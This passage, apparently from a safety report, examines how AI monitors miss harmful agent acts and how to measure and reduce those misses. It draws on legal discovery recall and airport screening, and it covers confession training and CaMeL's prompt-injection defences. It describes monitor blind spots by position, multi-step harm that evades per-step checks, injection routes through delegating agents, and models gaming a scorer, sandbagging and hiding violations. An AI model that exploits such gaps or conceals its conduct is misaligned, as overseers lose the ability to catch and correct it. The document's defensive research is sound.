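None of these experiments tested a language model, so they cannot show which marks would help an AI monitor. They do give developers a reason to test a marking scheme on its intended reader, since lawyers relied on capitals for more than a century before anyone checked whether they helped customers. Colour helped people, but a monitor that receives only extracted text gets no colour. Capitals survive extraction, and their failure to help people is not evidence of how a model would respond to them.

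A test should measure both whether the monitor notices a marked step and whether it flags it. A monitor might mention the step in its reasoning but fail to recognise it as harmful, or recognise the harm but not flag it. These failures need different remedies, and a test that only checks whether the monitor mentioned the step would miss both.

Marks are also likely to lose value as they multiply, whether software adds them or an agent reports its own misconduct. For a human reviewer with limited time, this follows from arithmetic even without the isolation effect. Suppose a transcript has 400 steps, one of them harmful, and the reviewer can read 20. If the reviewer picks at random among the marked steps and the harmful one is among them:

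*chance of reading the harmful step = steps the reviewer can read / steps marked*

The chance is 100% with 20 marks, 10% with 200, and 5% if every step has one, which is no better than having no marks. A monitor that reads the whole transcript does not have this limit, but too many marks might still make each one less informative.

A few accurate marks can cause a different problem if the reviewer stops looking elsewhere. In the same example, a reviewer who spends all 20 readings on marked steps will never read a harmful step that has no mark. Developers testing a marking scheme therefore need to include harmful acts that the marks miss, and compare the reviewer's recall on those acts with and without the marks.

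## Measuring what a reviewer missed, in lawsuits and airport screening

A party to a lawsuit can bury a damaging document without disguising it by handing it over among thousands of harmless ones. American federal courts have a rule against this, but the other side still has to find the document and can't easily tell how much its search has missed. Lawyers estimate this by checking a sample of the documents the search discarded. Airports test their screeners by showing them fake weapons and counting how many they miss.

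### Damaging documents among harmless ones

In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Under Rule 34(b)(2)(E) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the party handing them over must either produce them as it keeps them in the usual course of business or organise and label them to match the categories in the request. The rule's drafting committee added this requirement in 1980. Its note, printed in the U.S. Code's *Rule 34*, cites a 1977 American Bar Association report, which found that parties quite often mixed critical documents with others "in the hope of obscuring significance".

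Under either option, a party can't arrange its documents to hide a damaging one. But the rule doesn't limit how many harmless documents surround it, and a company's ordinary filing system may confuse an outsider. Under a later committee note on electronic files, in the U.S. Code (2011), a party that normally keeps its files searchable should not hand them over in a form that removes or seriously weakens that feature.

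Software that records an AI agent's steps in the order they happen protects a monitor against reshuffling in a similar way. But the agent still decides how many harmless steps to take before and after a harmful one.

### What the lawyers thought they had found

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested how well lawyers could search almost 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, held for the defence in a lawsuit over a train accident. The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned these into keyword searches. The lawyers judged the results and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. Work on a request ended only when a lawyer stated in writing that they were satisfied, which meant they believed they had more than 75% of the relevant documents.

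For 40 of the requests, Blair and Maron then looked for what the searches had missed. They took random samples from parts of the collection that seemed likely to contain more relevant documents, and the lawyers judged these without knowing where they came from. The searches had found an average of 20% of the relevant documents, ranging from 2.8% to 78.7%. These figures are upper limits, because relevant documents outside the sampled parts did not count as missed.

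The searches failed mainly because people had described the same thing in many ways. One request began with three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 others that led to more relevant documents. People involved in the accident, who were perhaps at fault, tended to use vaguer words for it than their critics did. Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours following the various names for one device and stopped only because they ran out of time.

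The lawyers saw only what the searches returned, and 79% of it was relevant. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) concludes that people often mistake high precision for high recall. Blair and Maron had checked this plausible explanation and found little support for it. When a lawyer was satisfied with the first set of results, its precision averaged 85%, and the difference from 79% could be chance. People may overestimate recall simply because they can't see what is missing. Grossman and Cormack also cite a 2009 experiment in which most participants thought they had found 51 to 60% of the relevant documents, when the average was 7%.

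A language model may miss different things than a keyword search does, because it does not depend on exact words. But like these lawyers, a developer who reads only a monitor's alerts does not see what the monitor missed.

### Sampling the discard pile

Lawyers now commonly check a search with an elusion test. They take a random sample of the discard pile, which is everything they do not plan to read or hand over, and count the relevant documents in it. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, give 2,395 documents as a typical sample. The estimate of recall is:

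*estimated recall = relevant documents found / (relevant documents found + size of discard pile × share of the sample that is relevant)*

The result of an elusion test depends on which documents count as discarded. Many law firms use software that ranks documents by likely relevance and learns from each human decision. Reviewers read from the top of the ranking and stop when few relevant documents remain. The usual test then samples only the documents that nobody has read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from an association of e-discovery specialists, shows the consequence with a hypothetical case of five million documents.

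| | Reviewers marked relevant | Reviewers marked irrelevant | Nobody read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Size of sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant documents in sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

The elusion test accepts the reviewers' 250,000 without checking them and adds the 80,000 from the last column, which gives a recall of 76%. Sampling all three groups gives an estimate of 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. Reviewers had seen and rejected most of the missing documents.

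O'Halloran and colleagues found gaps of this kind in a real lawsuit over the failure of an insurance company in Ireland. Barristers searched 169,000 documents for several topics. On five topics, the elusion test gave a recall estimate 16 to 36 percentage points higher than a blind check of all groups. In the worst case, the estimate was 91% instead of 55%. On a sixth topic, it was 14 points too low.

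O'Halloran and colleagues partly blame bias, since the original reviewers often judge the sample themselves and know it is supposed to contain nothing relevant. Their figures give this only limited support. When an independent person judged the same elusion samples, estimated recall fell on three topics but rose on six. Two co-authors, Grossman and Cormack, also hold the trademark for a rival search method that did better in the study. The paper's basic objection to the test doesn't depend on the study, though, because a sample of unread documents cannot reveal errors in the documents people read.

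Some courts have accepted the objection. An ACEDS article reports that in April 2025 the judge in a federal lawsuit over insulin prices rejected a defendant's plan to use an elusion sample alone and ordered samples from the whole collection. The article's author has advised the plaintiffs' lawyers in that litigation.

### A language model and 24 reviewers

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of a language-model tool, Relativity's aiR for Review, with a team of 24 people who used ranking software. Both worked on 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document was relevant only if it bore on whether the company had complied with federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, so neither the tool nor the team could judge relevance by subject alone.

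An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents from the entire collection without seeing either result, and found 73 relevant ones. The table combines figures from two sources. *Results Are In* is a summary on Relativity's website by Keeling, who co-wrote the study. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalyses the data.

| | Language-model tool | Team with ranking software |
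|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| 95% confidence interval for recall | 78–94% | 52–75% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Relevant share of what it discarded | 1% | 3% |
| Human working time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The team discarded about 880 of the 1,000 documents in the sample. Only 3% of those were relevant, but that 3% was 26 documents, more than a third of all the relevant ones. Likewise, a monitor can miss a large share of harmful material even when very little of what it doesn't flag is harmful.

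The team had estimated a recall of 100% from its own elusion test, in which it sampled the documents the software had never shown to anyone and found none relevant. That estimate was nearly right for the software, which had shown the reviewers 97% of the relevant documents, according to Cormack and Grossman. But the reviewers then rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered relevant.

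Cormack and Grossman argue that the headline comparison is unfair because the team's result counts only documents that both the software and a reviewer selected, whereas no reviewer filtered the language model's choices. If the same reviewers had filtered both, the language model's recall would have been 59.5%, slightly below the team's. The objection is sound for comparing two pieces of software, but a client who wants to know which complete process finds more of what the expert would want can still use the original figures.

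After the blind review, the expert looked again at 151 documents that he had rejected and the tool had selected. This time he could see the tool's reasons, and he changed ten documents to relevant. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, calculates that the expert had originally missed at least 12% of the relevant documents. Cameron adds that nobody knows whether the tool corrected the expert or merely persuaded him, because no second expert checked the changes and nobody tested whether the tool's reasons could also lead him to reverse a correct decision.

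The 88% may not carry over to other material. Cormack and Grossman think the heavy press coverage of the opioid lawsuits may limit how far the result applies to less famous cases. Researchers in medicine and other sciences use language models for a similar job, choosing which published studies to include in a review of the evidence. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) compared models on three such reviews. In 46 of 54 tests, the model missed more than half of the relevant papers, and no model did well on all three reviews.

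### Why a random sample is not enough for a monitor

Redgrave's random sample covered the whole collection, so it could reveal a loss at any stage. This is important for monitoring because losses compound across stages. In Grossman and Cormack's example, a keyword search, a ranking program and a human reviewer each keep 70% of the relevant documents, which leaves 34% at the end. If a summary of a transcript preserves 90% of harmful acts, the monitor flags 80% of those, and a person confirms 80% of the flags, overall recall is about 58%, although a test of the monitor alone would measure 80%.

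In Redgrave's sample, 7.3% of the documents were relevant, but harmful acts by AI agents are usually much rarer. If one transcript in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 will contain one harmful transcript on average, compared with 73 at a rate of 7.3%. To find 73, people would have to read about 73,000 transcripts.

An elusion test has the same difficulty. Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 transcripts and flags 1,000, of which 80 are harmful. People then read a random 1,000 of the 99,000 it did not flag and find no harmful ones. The formula gives a recall of 100%, but a sample of that size could contain no harmful transcripts even if 0.3% of the unflagged ones were harmful. In that case the monitor would have missed almost 300, and its true recall would be about 21%.

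### Rare targets and artificial threats

Airport screeners look for something even rarer, and rarity also makes people worse at finding it. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that imitated X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did. They also gave up sooner when they seldom found anything.

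Later researchers disagreed about the cause. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when people could take back a hasty answer, which suggests that they had often seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people given the same chance in a task more like baggage screening still missed many rare targets. In 2013 Wolfe and colleagues also found the effect in newly trained airport screeners.

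Threat image projection addresses both the shortage of test cases and the effect of rarity on attention. The software inserts an image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who notices it presses a button and learns that the threat was artificial, and one who misses it gets a message afterwards. Supervisors can calculate each screener's recall because they know how many threats the software inserted. Screeners also see threats often enough to keep expecting them.

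The two purposes interfere with each other slightly. Suppose one bag in a million contains a real weapon and the software adds an artificial one to every hundredth bag. Screeners then see threats about 10,000 times as often, and the test measures their performance under those conditions. If the airport switched the software off, screeners would probably miss a larger share of real weapons, and nobody would have a record of the change. Planting threats in 1% of bags may also not be enough, since Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers missed 30% of targets at that rate.

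Developers can test a monitor in the same way, by inserting known harmful acts into the transcripts it reads, mainly to measure what it misses. A model that reads each transcript separately has no memory of the clean ones before it, so it can't become discouraged as a person does. However, language models also found fewer harmful sentences when these made up a small share of a list. The people who check the monitor's alerts do remember earlier cases, and planted items could help keep them attentive.

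Another advantage of planted items over a sample of real documents is that the tester knows they are harmful, so the result does not depend on an expert who might change his mind.

### Average and worst-position miss rates

Planted items give a misleading result if the tester reports only an average. Suppose a monitor misses 50% of harmful acts in one tenth of the positions in a transcript and 2% everywhere else:

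*average miss rate = 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2% = 6.8%*

An author who places an act at random has a 6.8% chance of escaping notice, but finding the weak tenth raises that chance to 50%. If the tester plants 300 items evenly across the transcript, about 30 of them will be in the weak tenth, and the monitor will miss about 15 of those and 5 of the other 270. Testers should record where they put each item, because sorting the results by position would expose a problem that is hidden by the tolerable-looking total of 20 misses.

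The second example concerns a monitor that finds everything. Suppose it catches all 300 planted items. Its true miss rate need not be zero, since a monitor that misses one act in 1,000 would usually pass this test too. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

*(1 − miss rate)^300 = 0.05, which gives a miss rate of about 1%*

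The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of items approximates this upper limit. Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed how to interpret such results in a medical journal in 1983, and *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) still cites their article.

But that limit applies to the average over all positions. If the tester put 30 items in each of ten positions, the limit for any one position is three divided by 30, or 10%. A monitor that misses 10% of acts in one position and none elsewhere has an average miss rate of 1%, so it is within both limits. For 95% confidence about all ten positions at once, the limit for each rises to about 16%.

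Bringing the limit for each position down to 1% takes about 300 items in each of the ten positions, or 3,000 in total. Testing five kinds of harm separately takes 15,000. A developer can run that many tests on a monitor automatically, but human reviewers could not work through them. The calculation assumes that the items are independent, and 300 near-copies of one act in similar transcripts provide much less evidence than 300 different acts.

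### Harms that nobody planted

The limit of 1% holds only for acts like those the tester planted. If all 300 were file deletions, the result is little evidence of how well the monitor detects a leaked password. A tester who plants only the harms that come to mind resembles the paralegals who began with three key terms when at least 26 others were in use.

Planted items can also be too easy to catch. A harmful step that a tester inserts into an agent's transcript may clash with the steps around it, while the agent's own harmful act would follow from what it was doing. The monitor might then flag the planted step because of the clash and get credit for recognising the harm. Like the hidden phrases that caught reviewers at ICML, planted items are useful only as long as the reader can't recognise them as a test.

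Testing whether a monitor catches harmful acts spread over a long record is harder still. An agent might do damage through twenty steps that each look routine, and testers can't find out whether a monitor would connect them by planting single steps. They can plant whole sequences, but they have to think of them first, and there are far more possible sequences than single steps.

Developers still need random samples of real transcripts alongside planted items, because the samples can contain harms that no tester thought of. Rarity is again a problem, since a harm that occurs in one transcript in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of 1,000. If it does appear, the person reading the sample must still recognise it.

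## Defences compared

Planted items and random samples can show how much a monitor misses, but they do not make it miss less. Each defence below addresses a different weakness, and most address only that one.

| Defence | What it fixes | Main cost | Whose cooperation it needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the visible page with the extracted text | Text hidden from people | About a minute of computing per document | Nobody's | Good for known kinds of instruction |
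| Reading in small pieces | Low recall in long texts | False alarms, and lost links between pieces | Nobody's | Mixed |
| Reading again in a different order | Weak positions | A second reading and more false alarms | Nobody's | Indirect |
| Training for even use of the text | Weak positions | Training and testing | The monitor's developer | Indirect |
| Training agents to report their own violations | Acts that a monitor overlooks | Training, and some false reports | The agent's developer and the agent | Promising, but from small experiments |
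| Limiting what an agent can do | Damage from text or acts that nobody noticed | Fewer completed tasks | Whoever runs the agent | Strong for planted instructions |

### The same text for people and machines

Software can extract words from a file that a reader can't see on the page, so one defence is to compare the extracted text with the visible page. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that does this for PDF files and web pages. The tool first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble any of a short list of known instructions, such as a request for a positive review. For each match, it makes an image of that part of the page and uses optical character recognition to turn the image back into text. Any words that are in the extracted text but not in the image are probably hidden, whatever method the document's author used.

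Murray tried the tool on 119 real documents, mostly CVs and scientific papers. An instruction to AI systems was hidden in 113 of them and visible in the other six. The tool found all 113 and flagged none of the six. On 3,257 papers accepted by the 2025 ICML conference, it raised three false alarms, all because the character recognition had failed. The check took 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop, so one laptop could check all the conference papers in about 62 hours.

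The perfect score partly reflects how Murray collected the documents. Seventeen were papers from Lin's list, and Murray found the rest by searching the web for known phrases, much like the ones the tool looks for. The tool would not examine hidden text with unfamiliar wording. It would also skip the invented skills that some applicants hide in their résumés, because those contain no instruction. It could compare every passage, but then any misread word could cause a false alarm. ICML's organisers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers that year, yet the tool found none. The authors may have removed them by then, or the tool may have missed them.

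The check needs both the text extracted from the file and the text recognised from the page image. According to *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a detector that uses only extracted text may miss an attack that appears in the image, while one that uses only character recognition may miss text hidden in the file.

A court or conference can run this comparison itself. It could also give its AI tool only the text recognised from the page image, so that the tool reads roughly what a person would see. Neither measure helps with fine print or position effects.

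### Reading in small pieces

A monitor can split a long text into short sections and check each one separately. A harmful passage then makes up a larger share of the text being checked, and Chen and colleagues' tests of guardrails suggest that this should raise recall. But the monitor has many more chances to raise a false alarm because it judges every section.

The sentence-by-sentence results from the content-moderation experiment show how serious this can be. On toxic comments, Ghorbanpour and Fraser measured a recall of 98.4% and a precision of 28.4% for LLaMA-3, and 10.8% of the comments were toxic. The false-alarm rate follows from these three numbers:

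*false-alarm rate = prevalence × recall × (1 − precision) / (precision × (1 − prevalence))*

*= 0.108 × 0.984 × 0.716 / (0.284 × 0.892) = about 30%*

If only one sentence in 1,000 were harmful, LLaMA-3 would raise about 300 false alarms for each harmful sentence it found. Qwen2.5, with a false-alarm rate of 13%, would raise about 135, but it missed 5.5% of the toxic comments, while LLaMA-3 missed only 1.6%.

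Newer models may do much better. They would need to, because false alarms accumulate over a long text. If they are independent of each other:

*chance of flagging a harmless text = 1 − (1 − false-alarm rate per piece)^(number of pieces)*

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per piece, a monitor would flag 63% of harmless texts split into 1,000 pieces. Using fewer, larger pieces reduces this problem but brings back some of the difficulty of long inputs. Developers can also have a stronger model or a person review each flagged piece together with the text around it, but any harm dismissed in that review goes undetected.

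Splitting a text can also separate facts that matter only in combination. *ChunkRank* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on questions about documents, which the model read either in pieces or whole. On two sets of questions that needed one passage each, it scored 36 and 59 reading in pieces, and 35 and 57 reading the whole document. On questions that needed facts from several passages, it scored 34.6 reading in pieces and 55.1 reading the whole document. These documents averaged only about 1,300 tokens, and the experiment deliberately cut them into pieces of 256, so the result does not show that one long reading is better in general.

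Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate three kinds of loss:

*share of the ideal score kept = share kept after splitting the task × share kept after combining the results × share kept after errors within the pieces*

Better models can reduce errors within the pieces, but they cannot recover a link that the split removed. Xu and colleagues give the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. If each model reports only the second-smallest number in its own piece, the right answer may be missing from all the reports. Each model has to report its two smallest numbers, and another model then picks the second-smallest from those.

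Xu and colleagues also argue that if a single reading deteriorates faster than the text grows, reading in pieces must work better beyond some length. In their experiments, which used models from 2024, a weaker model that read in pieces could beat GPT-4o reading everything at once. GPT-6 Astra retrieves almost perfectly from texts of up to a million tokens, which suggests that texts must now be much longer before reading in pieces works better, at least for finding stated facts.

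A monitor that reads a transcript in pieces can miss harm that shows only when the pieces are combined. For example, an agent may read a password in one piece and contact an outsider in another. Each step may look harmless alone, so if the monitor gives only a verdict on each piece, both verdicts may be "safe". To catch the combination, it would have to report details that might matter later, and someone must decide beforehand what those details are. For a long transcript, the reports may also add up to a long text, and the model that combines them may overlook content at some positions in it.

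Overlapping pieces solve the smaller problem of passages split by a cut. *LLMs for LLMs* (2025), which deals with long legal documents, joins the end of each piece to the beginning of the next to make an extra piece, in which the split passage appears whole. This almost doubles the number of pieces, and it does not connect a clause on page 3 with a definition on page 90.

### Repeated readings and training for even use

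If one reading misses a share *a* of harmful passages and another misses a share *b*, it is tempting to multiply them. Two readings that each miss 20% would then miss only 4% together. The correct formula is:

*share that both miss = a × share of the first reading's misses that the second reading also misses*

The combined miss rate equals *a* × *b* only if the two readings' errors are independent. If both readings miss exactly the same passages, the rate stays at 20%.

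A shared position bias makes the errors dependent. The monitor in the earlier example misses half of the harmful acts in one tenth of a transcript and 2% of those elsewhere. Suppose that at any given position, each reading's misses are due to chance alone.

| | Highest miss rate for any passage | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 50% | 6.8% |
| Two readings in the same order | 25% | 2.5% |
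| Two readings, with different passages in the weak tenth | 1% | 0.2% |

Squaring the average miss rate would give 0.5% for two readings. If both readings use the same order, the true figure is about five times as high, because the second reading is weak in the same places as the first. Changing the order prevents this, since a passage in the weak tenth during one reading is in a better position during the other. If the order is random, an author who knows where the monitor reads badly also cannot predict where a passage will end up.

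These figures are optimistic. Some harmful acts are hard to recognise in any position, and the monitor may miss those every time. Reordering a transcript can also hide harm, because a command may look harmful only in light of what happened before it. Moving whole sections rather than single steps preserves more of that context but allows fewer possible orders. If a flag from either of the two readings triggers an alert, a false-alarm rate of 10% per reading can rise to 19% overall.

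Using a second model does not guarantee independent errors either. LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 come from different companies, but both detected harmful sentences best at the start of a list and worst at the end. Most large language models use the same basic design, so they may miss harmful content in some of the same positions. A developer has to count how often two monitors miss the same item, because this can't be calculated from their separate miss rates.

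Training the monitor to use all parts of a text equally well would remove the need for a second reading. A developer could put harmful passages at every position in the training examples, or adjust the model's attention, as Hsieh and colleagues did in 2024 to improve models' use of the middle of a text. Recent retrieval scores suggest that models can use every part equally well, at least for finding stated facts.

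Only someone with access to the model's internals can train it this way. A company that buys a monitor has to rely on the developer for this training. To know whether it worked, the company needs results for each position on the kind of text it will review, because a model can perform evenly across positions on one kind of text and be weak on another. Even performance is not enough, because a monitor could still miss 30% of harmful acts at every position.

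### Agents that report their own violations

Another defence is to require the author to disclose what the reader needs to know, rather than to improve the reader. Contract law does this when it makes a company present certain terms conspicuously. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the closest equivalent for AI agents, which is to train a model to admit its own violations in a separate output.

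After giving its main answer, the model is prompted to write a "confession". In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements. During training, another model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. That score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on the task loses no reward by admitting it.

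OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is easily mistaken for the share of violations it concealed, which depends on how often it broke instructions in the first place:

*share of violations not confessed = share of cases with an unconfessed violation / share of cases with any violation*

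The model failed to confess 8.8% of its violations if it broke its instructions in half of the cases, and 44% if it broke them in only a tenth.

Another experiment tested whether the model would learn to deceive the scorer. OpenAI used a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write sentences with a set number of words, which the scorer could not count well. The model being trained learned to write the required number after each sentence even when the sentence had a different length. Its answers fooled the scorer more and more often, but its confessions reported the trick, and their accuracy approached 100%.

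*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing the chances of reward. If a lie would fool the scorer half the time, honesty earns more as long as the scorer accepts a true confession more than half the time. A model that has cheated can usually show how it did so, and checking one fault that the model has pointed out is much easier than finding every fault in an answer.

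Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training, using an improved version of the method. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to admit a specific failure rather than say it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). There the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but left out the more important fact, that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models.

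Most unconfessed violations in OpenAI's experiments came from confusion rather than deceit. This is reassuring about the model's honesty, but it limits what confessions can reveal. An agent that has obeyed a planted instruction in a web page may believe it was doing what the user wanted, and so have nothing to confess. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about the rules it was given but leave out a problem nobody asked about. In their preliminary comparison, a monitor given the confession often did worse than one given the model's written reasoning, though those tests mostly measured whether a hint had influenced the answer, not whether the model had done something wrong.

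Without special training, self-reports are much less useful. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how they would behave in situations it described in general terms. Their direct answers had a correlation of only 0.04 with what they did, and the answers understated harmful behaviour. This suggests that developers cannot just ask an ordinary model whether it is safe. It does not contradict OpenAI's results, because predicting one's behaviour is harder than reporting on an answer just given.

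Models can also confess to things they have not done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B falsely admitted to four traits, such as inventing citations, in 17.5 to 20% of the relevant questions. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most one of 40 questions per trait. Even a false-confession rate of 2.5% would give reviewers about 25 false confessions for each true one if one run in 1,000 contained a violation.

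*Split Personality Training* (2026) objects that OpenAI's confession training changes the same weights that the model uses for its main answers, which could in theory make those answers worse. It proposes training honest reporting into a small set of additional weights and switching them off while the model does its task, so that the main answers cannot change.

The most serious limitation of a duty to disclose is that it works only on authors whom someone can train or penalise. Usually no one can do either to an outsider who plants text in a web page. A company with a known name has reason to comply, but a litigant with no licence to lose and little money may not. A misaligned agent can be trained, but the promise not to penalise confessions covers only its reward during training. Once the agent is in use, developers who read a serious confession would probably restrict or retrain it. An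 agent that foresees this and wants to avoid it has a reason to stay silent, and good results on tests of mostly minor cheating do not show that it would confess to something serious.

### Limits on what unnoticed text can do

Another approach is to accept that readers will miss things and reduce the damage. An agent that is allowed to read files but not delete them cannot carry out a planted instruction to delete one. This limit also holds if the agent itself is misaligned, as long as it cannot change its own permissions. Narrow permissions are simple to enforce, but many useful tasks require the agent to read outsiders' text and do something that could cause harm, such as sending an email.

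CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates these two activities. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. One model, the planner, sees only this request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the email and returns the address, but has no access to tools. The software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from.

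An instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox to a stranger has no effect, because the planner never receives it and the program has no such step. The planted text might still cause the second model to return a stranger's address. The software records that the address came from an untrusted email, so its policy is to send the reminder only if the address is already on a trusted list, and otherwise to ask the user.

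This protection does not depend on a model noticing the planted text, so a monitor's tendency to overlook text in certain positions cannot weaken it. Willison contrasts it with detectors that catch 99% of attacks, which are not good enough when an attacker can keep looking for the 1% they miss.

The main drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, cite CaMeL's published results with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, while 58% succeeded against an unprotected agent in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' own runs. But when there was no attack, CaMeL completed 53.6% of the tasks and the unprotected agent completed 83.0%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, adapted CaMeL's software to compare the two. CaMeL again stopped all the attacks,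 629 in this test, but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while the rival completed 59.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On a set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. CaMeL's planner has to write its program before it sees any results, so the researchers first had to add a description of each tool's output format.

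In a version of AgentDojo with several agents, CaMeL reduced the average rate of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded against Fable 5 in 1.5% of cases and against GPT-5.5 in none, so the benchmark can no longer be used to measure how much protection CaMeL adds to the best models. Those models may still need CaMeL, because the attacks came from a fixed public collection, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite tests in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model.

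The attacks that still succeeded all did so because CaMeL treats a user's request as trusted, and when one agent delegates to another, the second agent treats the first as its user. If the first agent includes text from an outside source in its request, the second agent's planner reads that text as a trusted instruction. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the system as a whole was not secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and outside data separately. No attack then succeeded, but the completion rate on the industrial tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average.

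CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a complete plan in advance, with alternatives for whatever the screen might show. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. Foerster and colleagues report that the protected agent kept up to 57% of the unprotected agent's performance, counting a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, the first attempt succeeded on only 28% of the tasks that the same model could do unprotected. The protected agent also used 1.88 times as many tokens.

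A fixed plan prevents an outsider from adding actions, but the content of the screen still determines which branch of the plan the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues showed that an outsider who controls part of a web page can mislead the model that reads the screen and send the agent down a branch meant for a different situation. They tried checking that model against the page's underlying code and against a second model, but both checks failed against some attacks. The second model came from a different developer, so its failure is another reason not to assume that two models make independent errors.

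CaMeL also does not protect against a misaligned planner, because the design trusts the planner to write the program. But it can make the planner easier to supervise. Foerster and colleagues point out that people or software can inspect a plan before the agent carries it out. A plan of about 200 lines is far shorter than many transcripts, and a reviewer who finds a harmful step can stop it before it runs. CaMeL does not help when the harm comes from leaving information out, because a model that omits an unfair clause from a contract summary has not exceeded its permissions.

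Courts set a similar limit on fine print when they refuse to enforce an extremely one-sided term, whether or not the customer noticed it. They often do this only after the customer has lost money, which may be acceptable when they can order repayment. But a leaked secret cannot be taken back, so a limit on an agent has to work before the agent acts.

A judge can also consider what the customer expected and how the term works in practice, while a permission is closer to a fixed rule. A permission is predictable, but it blocks harmless actions along with harmful ones, which is one reason protected agents complete fewer tasks. Someone also has to write and update the policies, which Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, finds hard to get right.

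CaMeL can leave uncertain cases to the user, but this relies on the human attention that the limit was supposed to make unnecessary. Willison warns that people who are constantly asked for approval may start agreeing to everything. A judge decides a few disputed terms after hearing both sides, whereas a user may have to approve dozens of actions a day based only on the agent's description.
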